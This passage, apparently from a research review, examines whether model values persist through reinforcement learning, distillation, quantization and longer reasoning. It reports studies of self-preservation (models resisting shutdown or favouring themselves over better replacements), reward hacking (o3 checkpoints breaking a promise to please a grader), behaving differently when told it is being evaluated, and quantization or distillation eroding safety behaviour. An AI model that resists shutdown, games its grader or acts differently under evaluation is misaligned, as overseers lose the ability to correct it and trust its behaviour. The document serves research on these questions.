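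The experiment is also weak evidence that reinforcement learning erases values, because the documents may never have changed how the model behaves in realistic situations, leaving nothing to erase. OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens of fiction and mock articles may have been too few, or that the documents may have come too late in training.

### A new aim or a better approximation

The o3 results seem at first to favour the view that values move with capability, but a supporter of the fixed-target view can also explain them. They would say that the training signal was always reward, and that a checkpoint that follows its grader more closely approximates that target better. On this account, the early checkpoint already put the grader's approval first but was bad at working out how to get it.

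Both sides can agree that the target of training stayed the same. They disagree about whether the model itself came to prefer breaking the promise and pleasing the grader over keeping the promise and failing the task. This can't be settled from the promise task results alone. The early checkpoint may have kept its promise 60% of the time because it ranked honesty higher, or because it often failed to connect what it had read about the grader with its current situation.

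Researchers could separate these by making the early checkpoint as good at predicting the grader as the late one. After training both on the documents, they would test their predictions by stopping each model partway through a task, showing it two ways to finish, and asking which the grader would score higher. They would then train the early checkpoint on examples of the grader's scores until the two were equally accurate, and give the late one a similar amount of extra training for comparison. Then they would let both complete new tasks without interruption.

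If the early checkpoint now broke its promise about 87% of the time, the original difference would have come from its understanding of the grader. If it still mostly kept its promise while correctly predicting that it would lose the reward by doing so, the later training would have changed the ranking. Højmark and colleagues found that better absorption of the documents doesn't explain the rise, which makes the second result more likely, but they didn't match the checkpoints in this way.

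Another useful check would be to measure each checkpoint's exchange rate between points from the grader and inconvenience to the user. The documents could describe graders that give different numbers of points for finishing a task quickly, and the tasks could cause the user different amounts of inconvenience, such as minutes spent fixing the code afterwards. Suppose the early checkpoint will make the user spend up to 10 minutes for one extra point, and the late one up to 30. A uniform drop in randomness can't produce that difference. A better understanding of the grader can't either, if both checkpoints predict the points and the minutes equally well.

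Even a clear change in the ranking would not show what the new aim is. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid modification or gain influence later, and the o3 study doesn't distinguish these motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training would favour equally, and adds that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. These motives would lead to different behaviour if the model believed that a grader was still scoring its work but that the developer would delete the scores unread. A model that wants approval for its own sake should still try to please the grader, while one that wants to avoid modification would have no reason to.

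## Whether a distilled model inherits its teacher's values

In distillation, developers train a student model to match a teacher whose choices anyone can measure. This makes the target easier to see than in reinforcement learning, where researchers have to infer it. If training brings a model closer to a fixed target, the student should come to make the same choices as its teacher, even on questions the training didn't cover.

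### Two ways to copy a teacher

In the older form of distillation, the teacher answers a set of questions and the student learns to predict those answers token by token. The student trains only on the teacher's text, so it never learns to recover from mistakes the teacher wouldn't make.

*On-policy distillation* deals with this by having the student write the answers while the teacher scores each token. The student thus determines where it gets guidance, as *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains, and the teacher supplies the target probabilities there. The score for a token is

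score = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student had a 5% chance of writing a word and the teacher would have had a 20% chance, the score is ln 4, or about 1.4, and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher's chance was 1%, the score is about −1.6, and training makes the word less likely.

*Muted Distillation* (2026) points out that this method penalises a student for writing what its teacher wouldn't, but not for leaving out what its teacher would. Suppose a teacher ends 10% of its answers with a safety warning and the student never does. The student's average penalty is only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, and because the student never writes a warning, the teacher never scores one highly. An on-policy student can therefore lose a teacher's rarer habits. In either form of distillation, a close match on the training questions doesn't guarantee a close match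 on other questions, since the approximation bound depends on the largest error rather than the average.

### Science answers from cautious and reckless teachers

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested whether a teacher model can pass a willingness to accept harm to its student through answers to science questions. Tang and Yen used 22 unfinished sentences to train one copy of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B to accept harm and another to avoid it. One sentence described a change with a 2% chance of injuring someone. The harm-avoiding copy learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting copy learned to treat 2% as low enough to go ahead.

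They measured the result with ManagerBench, in which a model must choose between an operational goal and people's safety. In one scenario, a delivery company's AI can halve delivery times, but doing so carries a 5% risk of minor injuries to pedestrians. *Harm avoidance* is the share of such scenarios in which the model picks the safe option. The training did not significantly change the copies' general ability or how often they refused harmful requests.

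The teachers then answered 16,364 ordinary questions, mostly about science and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that every teacher had answered correctly at least once, and trained each student on one teacher's correct answers. Those answers contained no harmful requests or refusals. The table gives harm avoidance for the teachers and students.

| Model | Before distillation | With the original teacher | With the harm-accepting teacher | With the harm-avoiding teacher |
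|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | – | 50.6% | 24.9% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |

In eight of the nine cases, the student ended closer to its teacher's rate than it started. The exception was Granite with the harm-accepting teacher, whose rate it already nearly matched. With that teacher, Ministral's harm avoidance rose and Qwen2.5-7B's fell, as we would expect if both were moving toward the teacher's rate from opposite sides, though Qwen2.5-7B's fall was small enough to be chance. Qwen2.5-7B is an older Alibaba model, so only Ministral, from Mistral, and Granite, from IBM, come from a different family than the teacher.

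Greater ability can't explain why the students diverged. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on new science questions rose from 37% to between 55% and 58% with all three teachers, but its final harm avoidance ranged from 31.0% to 58.7% depending on the teacher.

The students of the two trained teachers differed by 27.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 23.5 for Granite. When Tang and Yen repeated the training twice with different random seeds, the gaps were smaller but still large, at 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite.

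The students may have learned general caution more than concern for people. ManagerBench also includes scenarios that put only property at risk, where the sensible choice is to pursue the goal. Qwen2.5-7B made that choice 93.5% of the time before distillation and 85.4% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher.

Transfer was much weaker when Tang and Yen used a Mistral model as the teacher. The teacher's two trained copies were 27 points apart in harm avoidance, but their students were only about 14 points apart for Qwen2.5-7B, 6 for Ministral and 0 for Granite. Ministral comes from the same company as the teacher, but that evidently didn't increase transfer much. Tang and Yen don't know why this teacher had less influence.

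The students' willingness to fulfil harmful requests didn't depend consistently on which teacher they had, which is unsurprising because the teachers hardly differed in that respect. But the students didn't simply copy their teachers. On one test, Qwen2.5-7B went from fulfilling 34% of harmful requests to between 41% and 49%, although all of its teachers fulfilled about 30%. Training on science answers seems to have made it less likely to refuse, whichever teacher wrote them.

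### The words on which the teachers differ

To find out what carried the difference, Tang and Yen gave both trained teachers the same partial answer at every position and recorded which token each ranked most likely to come next. A *divergence token* is one that the teacher that wrote the answer predicts but the other doesn't. Only about 2% of tokens were divergence tokens, and the most common were ordinary words, punctuation and formatting marks. For example, "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, and never in the other teacher's.

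Many of the words with the largest differences also appear in the 22 training sentences. The harm-avoiding teacher had learned endings that contained "hold", "outcome" and "alone", and the harm-accepting teacher had learned ones with "how", "round" and "spread". The teachers may therefore have reused wording from their training in their science answers. If so, a teacher whose values came from broader training might leave fainter traces in its answers.

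Tang and Yen then trained new students while ignoring the divergence tokens, and compared them with students trained while ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The gap in harm avoidance fell 64% for Granite, from 26.1 points to 9.5, and 28% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 27.1 to 19.6. Accuracy on science questions didn't change significantly.

The result for Granite is convincing because the 17-point reduction is much larger than the 7-point spread between repeated runs of the original experiment. For Qwen2.5-7B, the reduction is smaller than that spread, so some or all of it could be due to chance. A gap remained in both students, so these tokens don't account for the whole effect.

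### Attempts to remove the difference

The harm-avoiding teacher still produced the more harm-avoiding student after another model paraphrased the answers, which might be expected to erase the teacher's verbal habits. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained students paraphrase the answers, then trained each student on each set, and the result held in all nine combinations. When Qwen2.5-7B did the paraphrasing, about 65% of the words that had been divergence tokens were still divergence tokens in the new version.

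The rewriter had a large influence of its own. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers lowered its harm avoidance by 10 points if Ministral had rewritten the answers, and raised it by 11 points if Granite had. A developer who paraphrases training data to remove one model's influence may therefore add another's.

Later safety training didn't reliably remove the difference either. Tang and Yen trained students of the original and harm-accepting teachers on pairs of answers in which the safer one was preferred. Harm avoidance rose in all of them, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still scored lower, at 39.3% against 52.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.5% against 72.5% for Granite. The training narrowed Granite's gap from 17 points to 7.

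After fine-tuning on the safer answers alone, harm avoidance fell below 8% in every student, and the students fulfilled many more harmful requests. The difference between the teachers nearly vanished, but only because hardly any harm avoidance was left.

The effect also appeared in on-policy distillation, where the students trained only on text they had written themselves. Granite divides text into different tokens than Qwen3-32B does, so Tang and Yen used a method from *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) and scored short stretches of text that both models could divide cleanly. Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance was 28.4% with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. Granite's was 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps are smaller than those from training on teachers' text, but the two experiments used different training settings, so on-policy distillation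 isn't necessarily safer.

### Opinions passed on through unrelated tasks

Liu and colleagues found a similar but much weaker effect for political and social opinions. Their teachers were the Llama 3.1 8B models they had trained on survey answers in various proportions. For each pair of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, they chose one teacher that leaned toward each group. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets: a test of common sense, a general-knowledge exam and school mathematics problems. Three smaller models learned from these answers, none of which were to survey questions.

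The students leaned the same way as their teachers for every task, every pair of groups and every kind of teacher training. However, on the survey questions that the teachers' training had covered, the two sets of teachers were 62.8 points apart on average, and their students were only 1.5 to 5.6 points apart, so the students inherited between 2% and 9% of the difference. On the common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the students saw only the number or letter of the teacher's answer, which may have carried less of the teacher's leaning than the worked solutions in Tang and Yen's experiment.

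Some of the transfer might come from habits of choosing particular option numbers rather than from opinions. The teachers had learned their opinions partly as preferences for particular option numbers, and reversing the order of the survey options usually reversed their apparent leanings. On the common-sense questions, they answered "1" between 13% and 95% of the time, depending on the teacher, although "1" was correct for about half of the questions. A student that learned to favour high numbers could therefore appear to have learned an opinion. But the leanings also passed through the exam, which used letters, and the mathematics problems, which had no options, so number habits probably aren't the whole explanation.

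Liu and colleagues didn't filter the answers for correctness, so wrong answers could have carried some of the leaning. Tang and Yen's experiment is therefore better evidence that correct answers can carry a teacher's values.

### Number sequences and a shared starting point

A student can even pick up a preference from lists of numbers. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 as *subliminal learning* and published a newer version of the work in *Nature* in 2026. Researchers tell a teacher that it loves owls, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then train a student on the rest. The student often becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

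Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, using Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3.1% of the time before training and 91.1% afterwards. A student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference named it 2.9% of the time, so training on numbers did not by itself create the preference.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If a teacher and student start with identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step, a small step by the student towards matching the teacher's output on any input can't move the student away from the teacher.

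A model with two weights, u and v, shows why. Suppose its liking for owls is 2u + v and its tendency to write the number 7 is u + 3v, with both weights starting at zero. A training step of size 0.1 that makes the teacher like owls more raises u by 0.2 and v by 0.1, which also raises its tendency to write 7 by 0.5. The student then learns from the teacher to write 7 more often. With the same step size, its u rises by 0.05 and its v by 0.15. This raises its liking for owls by 0.25, even though its training included nothing about owls.

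If the tendency to write 7 were −u − 3v instead, the teacher would write 7 less often. The student would copy that, and its liking for owls would still rise by 0.25, because the two minus signs cancel. In general, the student's liking for owls changes by

(teacher's step size) × (student's step size) × (g · h)²

In the example, g = (2, 1) lists how much each weight affects the liking for owls, and h = (1, 3) lists how much each weight affects writing 7. Their product g · h is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, so the change is 0.1 × 0.1 × 5² = 0.25. The change is never in the wrong direction, because a square can't be negative.

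This cancellation depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. In a student with different starting weights, liking for owls might be 2u − v, and the same lesson about the number 7 would lower it by 0.05. Li and colleagues tested this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher had some extra outputs that its training ignored, and the student learned only to match those outputs on random noise. The student then recognised 75% of real digits if it had started from the same weights as the teacher, and 9.5%, about the rate of guessing, if it hadn't.

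The proof covers only one training step, but real training takes many. Li and colleagues found that individual steps in their digit experiment were noisy but tended to move the student in the right direction, so the effect built up. The theorem also fits the animal experiments only loosely, because the teacher in those experiments usually gets its preference from a prompt rather than from a change to its weights.

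The effect can depend heavily on the system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt but only 13% without it, compared with 9% before training.

They also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. Researchers often train a small add-on instead, using a method called LoRA, because it takes less computing power. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, confirmed that the method matters. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time with the smallest possible add-on, but 3% of the time when all its weights could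 change. With far more data, training all the weights also passed on the preference, so the effect can occur without LoRA.

Feng and colleagues suspect that restricting the training favours simple solutions. A student that can change only in a few ways may match thousands of number sequences most easily by adopting the preference behind them. The other distillation experiments, by Tang and Yen and by Liu and colleagues, trained their students with LoRA, which restricts training in this way. A company that trains all of a student's weights might therefore see smaller effects.

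Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider their chosen traits, such as favourite animals and trees, simplistic. Tang and Yen's results suggest that more complex traits can also pass between models, but probably by a different route. Their student models started from different weights than the teachers, so the theorem doesn't apply. Feng and colleagues also report that subliminal learning through numbers is weak between models with different starting weights. Ordinary prose can carry other clues, such as the teacher's choice of words.

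### A shift towards the teacher

These experiments partly fit the fixed-target view, because students tend to move towards their teachers even on questions unlike the training data. But how far they move varies enormously. The theorem shows only that a step won't move a student away from its teacher, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment the students picked up almost none of their teachers' leaning.

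A student can choose safety about as often as its teacher without choosing it in the same scenarios. The harm-avoiding Qwen3-32B chose safety in 56.3% of scenarios and its Qwen2.5-7B student in 58.7%. If the two models' choices were independent, they would agree in only about 51% of scenarios. To find out whether the student ranks outcomes as its teacher does, researchers would need to compare the models' choices scenario by scenario, along with their exchange rates between outcomes such as injuries and delivery times.

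Developers commonly check a teacher model's answers for correctness before training a student model on them. This removes wrong answers, but it doesn't remove the teacher's influence on the student's values, because cautious and reckless teachers can solve the same problem correctly in slightly different words. To find out which values a student has inherited, developers have to test its choices directly, including on subjects that weren't in its training data.

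## Whether a quantized copy behaves like the original

Quantization rounds a model's existing weights, with no teacher and usually no further training. If a model gets its values mainly from its training data, as Pope argues, a copy that is nearly as capable as the original should also make nearly the same choices.

### Rounding a row of weights

A 4-bit weight can take only sixteen values. A simple method splits each row of weights into groups, often of 64, and spaces sixteen levels evenly between the lowest and highest weight in each group. Every weight then moves to the nearest level. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write this as

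Q(x) = s × round((x − z) / s) + z

where s is the gap between levels and z sets where the levels start. Suppose a group has just five weights, running from −0.30 to 0.45. Fifteen gaps have to cover a range of 0.75, so each gap is 0.05.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | −0.30 | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Rounded weight | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
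| Error | 0 | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 | 0 |

Rounding moves no weight by more than half a gap, but the effect on the model also depends on where the errors fall. The model multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results. If the inputs are 1, 3, 1, 1 and 1, the original row gives 0.29 and the rounded row gives 0.35. If the second and third errors changed places, the rounded row would give 0.27, which is lower than the original result instead of higher.

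Two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, use sample text to choose rounded values that change the model's output less. People who make quantized copies often check them by measuring how much probability the copy gives to ordinary text. This measure is an average, so it can stay close to the original's even if the copy has changed a lot on a few kinds of request.

### Two copies that moved in opposite directions

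Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies on the same prompts. One test used 562 harmful requests and supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, which the model had to continue. The other used 400 prompts written to get around a model's refusals and let the model write the whole reply. A language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked. The table gives the percentage-point change in each model's compliance rate after quantization.

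| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply begun for the model | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Model begins its own reply | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: Qwen2.5-3B's rise from 18.0% to 24.2%, and Llama-3.2-3B's fall from 45.0% to 34.8%.

The size of the rise is uncertain. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which copy had written which, and by those labels Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rose by 19.4 points, with a margin of error from 6 to 33. Much of the disagreement between Kaya and the judge was over replies that hit the length limit just as they began to comply. Kaya usually labelled these as harmful, but the judge often didn't.

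The quantized Llama copy refused plain, safe requests about as often as the original did, but it refused 15.2% of harmless requests phrased like attempts to get around its refusals, up from 9.5%. The copy seems to have become more sensitive to that phrasing rather than better at recognising harm.

### Changed answers and changed rates

Kaya used 8-bit copies, which have 256 levels per weight, as a control. These copies assigned almost the same probability to ordinary text as the originals did. But in the first test, the judge's verdict changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B, while the overall compliance rate hardly changed. Many of these replies were borderline between complying and refusing. A tiny disturbance can change an early word, and the rest of the reply depends on that word.

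A changed answer to a single prompt is weak evidence that quantization has changed what a model tends to do. For the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, the verdict changed on 104 of the 562 prompts in the first test, or nearly a fifth, with 52 changes in each direction. But when Kaya ran the original model twice with random sampling, the two runs disagreed on 18.9% of prompts. A run of the original and a run of the 4-bit copy disagreed on only slightly more, 19.4%.

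A changed rate is stronger evidence because random changes mostly cancel out. For Qwen2.5-3B, 101 verdicts changed, 68 towards compliance and 33 away from it. If each change were a coin flip, the two counts would typically differ by about √101, or 10, but they differed by 35.

Overall rates can also miss changes, since a copy could become stricter about one subject and more lenient about another while its overall rate stayed the same. To detect that, researchers would need to sample many replies to each prompt or compare rates subject by subject.

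### Other errors of the same size

The two shifts might have been a general reaction to damage. To test this, Kaya made six versions each of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with fake rounding errors as large as the real ones. For each model, three versions had the real errors shuffled within their groups, and three had random numbers instead. On average, the Qwen versions complied 0.4 points more often than the original, and the Llama versions complied 1.1 points less often. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

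Kaya also reversed, halved and doubled the real errors. The table gives the change in compliance in the test where each model had shifted.

| Size of the error | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Actual 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Double | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Behaviour changed almost in proportion to the rounding error, so the direction of each shift depended on the particular errors. A general rise in randomness wouldn't explain the Llama result either, since it would tend to pull the rate towards 50%, and the rate fell from 45% to 35%.

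Random errors can change a model's compliance even when their average effect is near zero. Individual random versions of Llama-3.2-3B ranged from 7.3 points less compliant to 6.5 points more. The real copy fell outside that range, but six versions are too few to say how unusual it was, and its result may be due to chance.

The usual checks wouldn't have caught these shifts. The half-size error barely changed the probability that Llama-3.2-3B assigned to ordinary text, but the model already complied 5.8 points less often. The number of bits was also a poor predictor of the shifts. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for running models on personal computers, did not significantly shift either model, while another format with the same number of bits per weight did shift Qwen2.5-3B.

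### Why close decisions change first

The *margin* of a decision is how far the winning option's score is ahead of the other's. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied 16 language models and, as Kaya reports, found that quantization shrinks margins rather than just adding noise. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives their formula for a margin m after quantization:

m′ ≈ c × m + b

with c usually below 1. Shrinking a margin can't reverse a decision by itself, because a positive number multiplied by a positive c is still positive. The constant b can. Let m be the margin in favour of complying, with c at 0.8 and b at −0.5. A margin of 0.3 becomes −0.26, so the model now refuses, while a margin of 3 becomes 1.9 and the model still complies. A negative b moves every decision towards refusal, which changes the rate. Random errors reverse decisions in both directions, which mostly changes individual answers.

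*Sirius-Tiamat* tested the formula on a small model built to make decisions and found almost no shrinkage, but the shift, b, went from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits, and the noise grew. The relative sizes of shrinkage, shift and noise therefore probably differ from model to model.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied how rounding affects reward models' preferences between pairs of answers. If rounding adds bell-curve noise with spread σ to the margin, the chance that a preference reverses is

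P(reversal) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

A preference with a margin of 0.5σ would reverse about 31% of the time, and one with a margin of 2σ about 2% of the time. The formula somewhat overestimated the number of reversals in all 30 combinations of model and method, but in each combination at least 89% of the preferences that reversed had margins below 2σ.

4-bit rounding changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of the reward models' preferences. In one model with a billion weights, 60 correct judgements became wrong and 59 wrong ones became correct, so its accuracy stayed almost the same. Rounding changed fewer preferences in larger models. One rounding method changed 6.8% of preferences in a Qwen3-based model with 0.6 billion weights and 1.2% in one with 8 billion.

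These results fit the fixed-target view's prediction that an upgrade will mostly reverse weak preferences. But they aren't strong evidence for the view, because almost any small disturbance would reverse close decisions first.

### Wider audits of refusal

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) covered more formats, testing 51 combinations of model and format across six models of up to about 7 billion weights. As judged by a language model, refusal rates shifted by as much as 57 points in AWQ copies and 51 in GPTQ copies, but by no more than 3 in Q4_K_M copies. In nine combinations, refusal rates fell by at least 12 points on a second measure while text quality held steady or improved. In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 points even though the text quality score rose.

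The two studies got different results for the same model. In Kadadekar's tests, an AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B had a refusal rate 23 points lower than the original's. In Kaya's, an AWQ copy complied about as often as the original, and a GPTQ copy complied slightly less often. Different prompts may explain part of this difference. Two AWQ copies of one model can also have different rounding errors, and Kaya's experiments suggest that this alone could cause audits to produce different results.

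Kharinaev and colleagues audited 66 quantized variants in 2025. Kaya reports that they found no method that was consistently safest. Wee and colleagues cite the same audit as evidence that quantization can erase safety training. They argue that standard methods try to reproduce the model's outputs accurately without checking whether they preserve its behaviour.

In their own tests, which also rounded the numbers passed between a model's layers, the four best existing quantization methods cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on a safety exam from 62.6 to between 51.6 and 57.5. The pretrained model, before any safety training, had scored 50.3. But the copies also lost three to six points on tests of general ability, so some may have become worse at exams in general. Kaya's Llama copy also doesn't seem to have lost its safety training, since it refused more.

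### Preferences other than refusal

Nearly all this work measures one behaviour, refusal, rather than how models rank outcomes. Refusal may also survive quantization better than other behaviours, because developers train it directly. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that models kept refusing openly harmful requests at lower precision while their open-ended answers became more biased, and attributes this to refusals having wider margins. In a study of social bias in 50 quantized models, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found that up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall score. Answers the model was unsure of before quantization were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

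A quantized copy may also make the same choices more consistently than the original. Kurtskhalia (2026), in *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias*, asked Qwen3 models to recommend car brands. After 4-bit quantization, the version with 8 billion weights was 5.1 points more likely to name the same brand in two answers to the same question. When asked about a car for someone who could only charge it at public stations, it named Tesla in all 20 answers, up from 13 of 20 before quantization. Tesla was already the favourite, so the increase need not mean the model had a new preference. Most questions showed no change, and the versions with 14 and 32 billion weights showed no such effect overall.

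Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Personality Meets Quantization*, gave six models a Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 personality types. Nine of the twelve 4-bit copies got the same type as their originals. This is a coarse measure, since the original models fell into only two types and a copy's answers could change a lot without changing its type.

In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) come closest to testing a preference directly. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to favour pandas, some on number sequences from a teacher model that favoured pandas and others on ordinary text that mentioned pandas. They then quantized these copies with two 4-bit methods, HQQ and NF4, whose rounding errors were almost equal in size. The table shows how likely the models were to name the panda as their favourite animal, averaged over two training runs.

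| How the model learned the preference | 16 bits | HQQ, 4 bits | NF4, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | 54% | 64% | 29% |
| Text about pandas | 51% | 51% | 52% |
| No panda training | 17% | 17% | 18% |

Shuffling the rounding errors again made a large difference. Depending on the shuffle, the preference learned from numbers was between 0.2 and 1.6 times as strong as at 16 bits. Rounding changed how strongly the preference showed in the model's answers even though both methods preserved more than 99% of the change that training had made to the weights.

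The preference learned from text was much steadier, which is reassuring because developers mostly train models on ordinary text. However, the models learned it from text in only 9 training steps, compared with 342 for the numbers, so the two kinds of training also changed the weights by different amounts. Masud and Shefa can't tell whether the kind of data or the size of the weight change mattered. They also tested only one animal and one base model.

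No study appears to have fitted a full preference ranking to a model before and after quantization. Researchers could do this with existing methods by fitting a utility model to the original twice, and then to several 4-bit copies with different rounding errors. If only closely ranked options changed places and exchange rates stayed within the original's own variation, the copies would have kept the original's effective values. If exchange rates moved in a different direction in each copy, the rounding errors would be the likely cause. Until then, Mazeika and colleagues' assumption that an 8-bit copy could stand in for Llama 3.1 405B seems reasonable, because 8-bit copies kept their overall rates in both Kaya's tests and the panda experiment. Those tests used far smaller models, however.

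## Whether thinking longer changes what a model chooses

Extra thinking time doesn't change a model's weights, unlike quantization, which changes them slightly, so if a model chooses differently when it thinks longer, further training can't be the reason. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes several ways to use the extra computation. The model can write one longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or write many complete answers, from which a program keeps one.

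### Asking a model about being switched off

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. One task used 953 questions about survival that people had written for an earlier Anthropic study. A typical question asks the model whether it is okay with its developers' decision to unplug it now that they have built a better assistant.

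The researchers put each question to each model three times at several reasoning lengths. They gave the Claude models and the open models a budget of up to 16,384 reasoning tokens, with a keyword such as "think harder" and an instruction to use the whole budget. They also tested these models with reasoning switched off. Reasoning can't be switched off in OpenAI's models, so they tested those only at low, medium and high effort.

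As its reasoning grew longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at 71–72% for DeepSeek R1. With 953 questions, Sonnet 4's drop is too large to be sampling noise, though o3's smaller rise is less certain. But the researchers chose this task from 15 safety tasks because it had a clear trend, and most of the others showed flat or noisy results. The study therefore isn't evidence that longer reasoning generally makes models favor their own survival.

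The instructions changed even though the weights stayed the same. Telling a model to spend thousands of tokens on whether it minds being shut down may itself suggest that there is something to find. The researchers also ran some tasks with no stated token budget, but the survival result comes from the version that set one.

### Uncovering a preference or making one up

Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to dismiss the question with lines such as "I don't have a sense of self-preservation or fear of discontinuation". With the largest budget, it often wrote of "a deep reluctance" to stop, while wondering whether the feeling was only simulated. There are at least three ways to read the change:

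- Reasoning uncovered a preference that the model already had and that its quick answers didn't express.
- Reasoning constructed the preference. The model wrote a few introspective sentences, continued in the same vein, and chose the answer that fitted.
- Reasoning replaced a stock reply that training had taught the model to give when asked about shutdown.

The stock-reply reading is compatible with either of the others because it doesn't explain where the new answer comes from. By itself, it predicts a drop as soon as reasoning begins and little change afterwards. Several models showed this pattern on questions about accepting changes to their goals. But Sonnet 4's answers about survival kept changing as its reasoning budget grew. With 1,024 tokens, it already admitted that it preferred to continue, but it tended to discuss shutdown as a practical business decision. With 16,384, its language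 was more emotional.

Another of the study's tasks makes the second reading more plausible. The models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it examples of other students and their grades largely fixed the problem. The model used the extra reasoning to bring in other plausible considerations, and it would be strange to say that this uncovered its true view of grades. The worse predictions are also a problem for the fixed-target view, which would lead us to expect smaller errors from more computation.

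Researchers could test the stock-reply reading by turning reasoning off and raising the issue indirectly, for instance by having the model choose between two projects, one of which would lead to its replacement. If the model were already about as reluctant to be replaced as it is after long reasoning, the stock reply would explain most of the gap.

Asking the model each question 100 times with long reasoning could help show whether reasoning uncovers an existing preference or constructs a new one. A 47% rate of accepting shutdown could mean that the model always accepts on 47% of the questions and never on the rest, or that it accepts about half the time on every question. An existing preference should produce results closer to the first pattern. The second pattern would suggest that the answer depends on the particular chain of reasoning, which is plausible because Hägele and colleagues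 found more random error in longer reasoning.

A model might also construct the same preference every time, so a control question would help, such as whether it minds a new typeface in its documentation. If the model also expressed deep reluctance about the typeface after 16,000 tokens of thought, its reluctance about shutdown would be much weaker evidence of a preference it already had.

### Tests on newer models

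*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) measures self-preservation by the choices models make rather than by what they say they want. In each of 1,000 scenarios, a model saw the test scores of an installed AI system and a slightly better replacement, and was asked whether to switch. It answered once as the installed system and once as the replacement, with the same scores both times. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model favoured itself in both roles.

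| Model | Reasoning setting | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Low | 69.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medium | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | High | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 41.6% |

More reasoning made these models favour themselves less, the opposite of what happened with Sonnet 4. But the two studies measured different things. A model told to play the installed system may argue for keeping that system because its role calls for it, and reasoning may help it notice that the scores don't support the argument.

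A low rate isn't always a sign of good judgement either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%, but when Migliarini and colleagues used the published scores of real models, it agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with worse scores.

Reasoning may also help a model work out what a test is measuring. When the researchers added the words "This is an evaluation", the rate for a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, while the rate for the non-reasoning version hardly changed. This is only weak evidence, because the reasoning version's rate varied by about 15 points between repeated runs.

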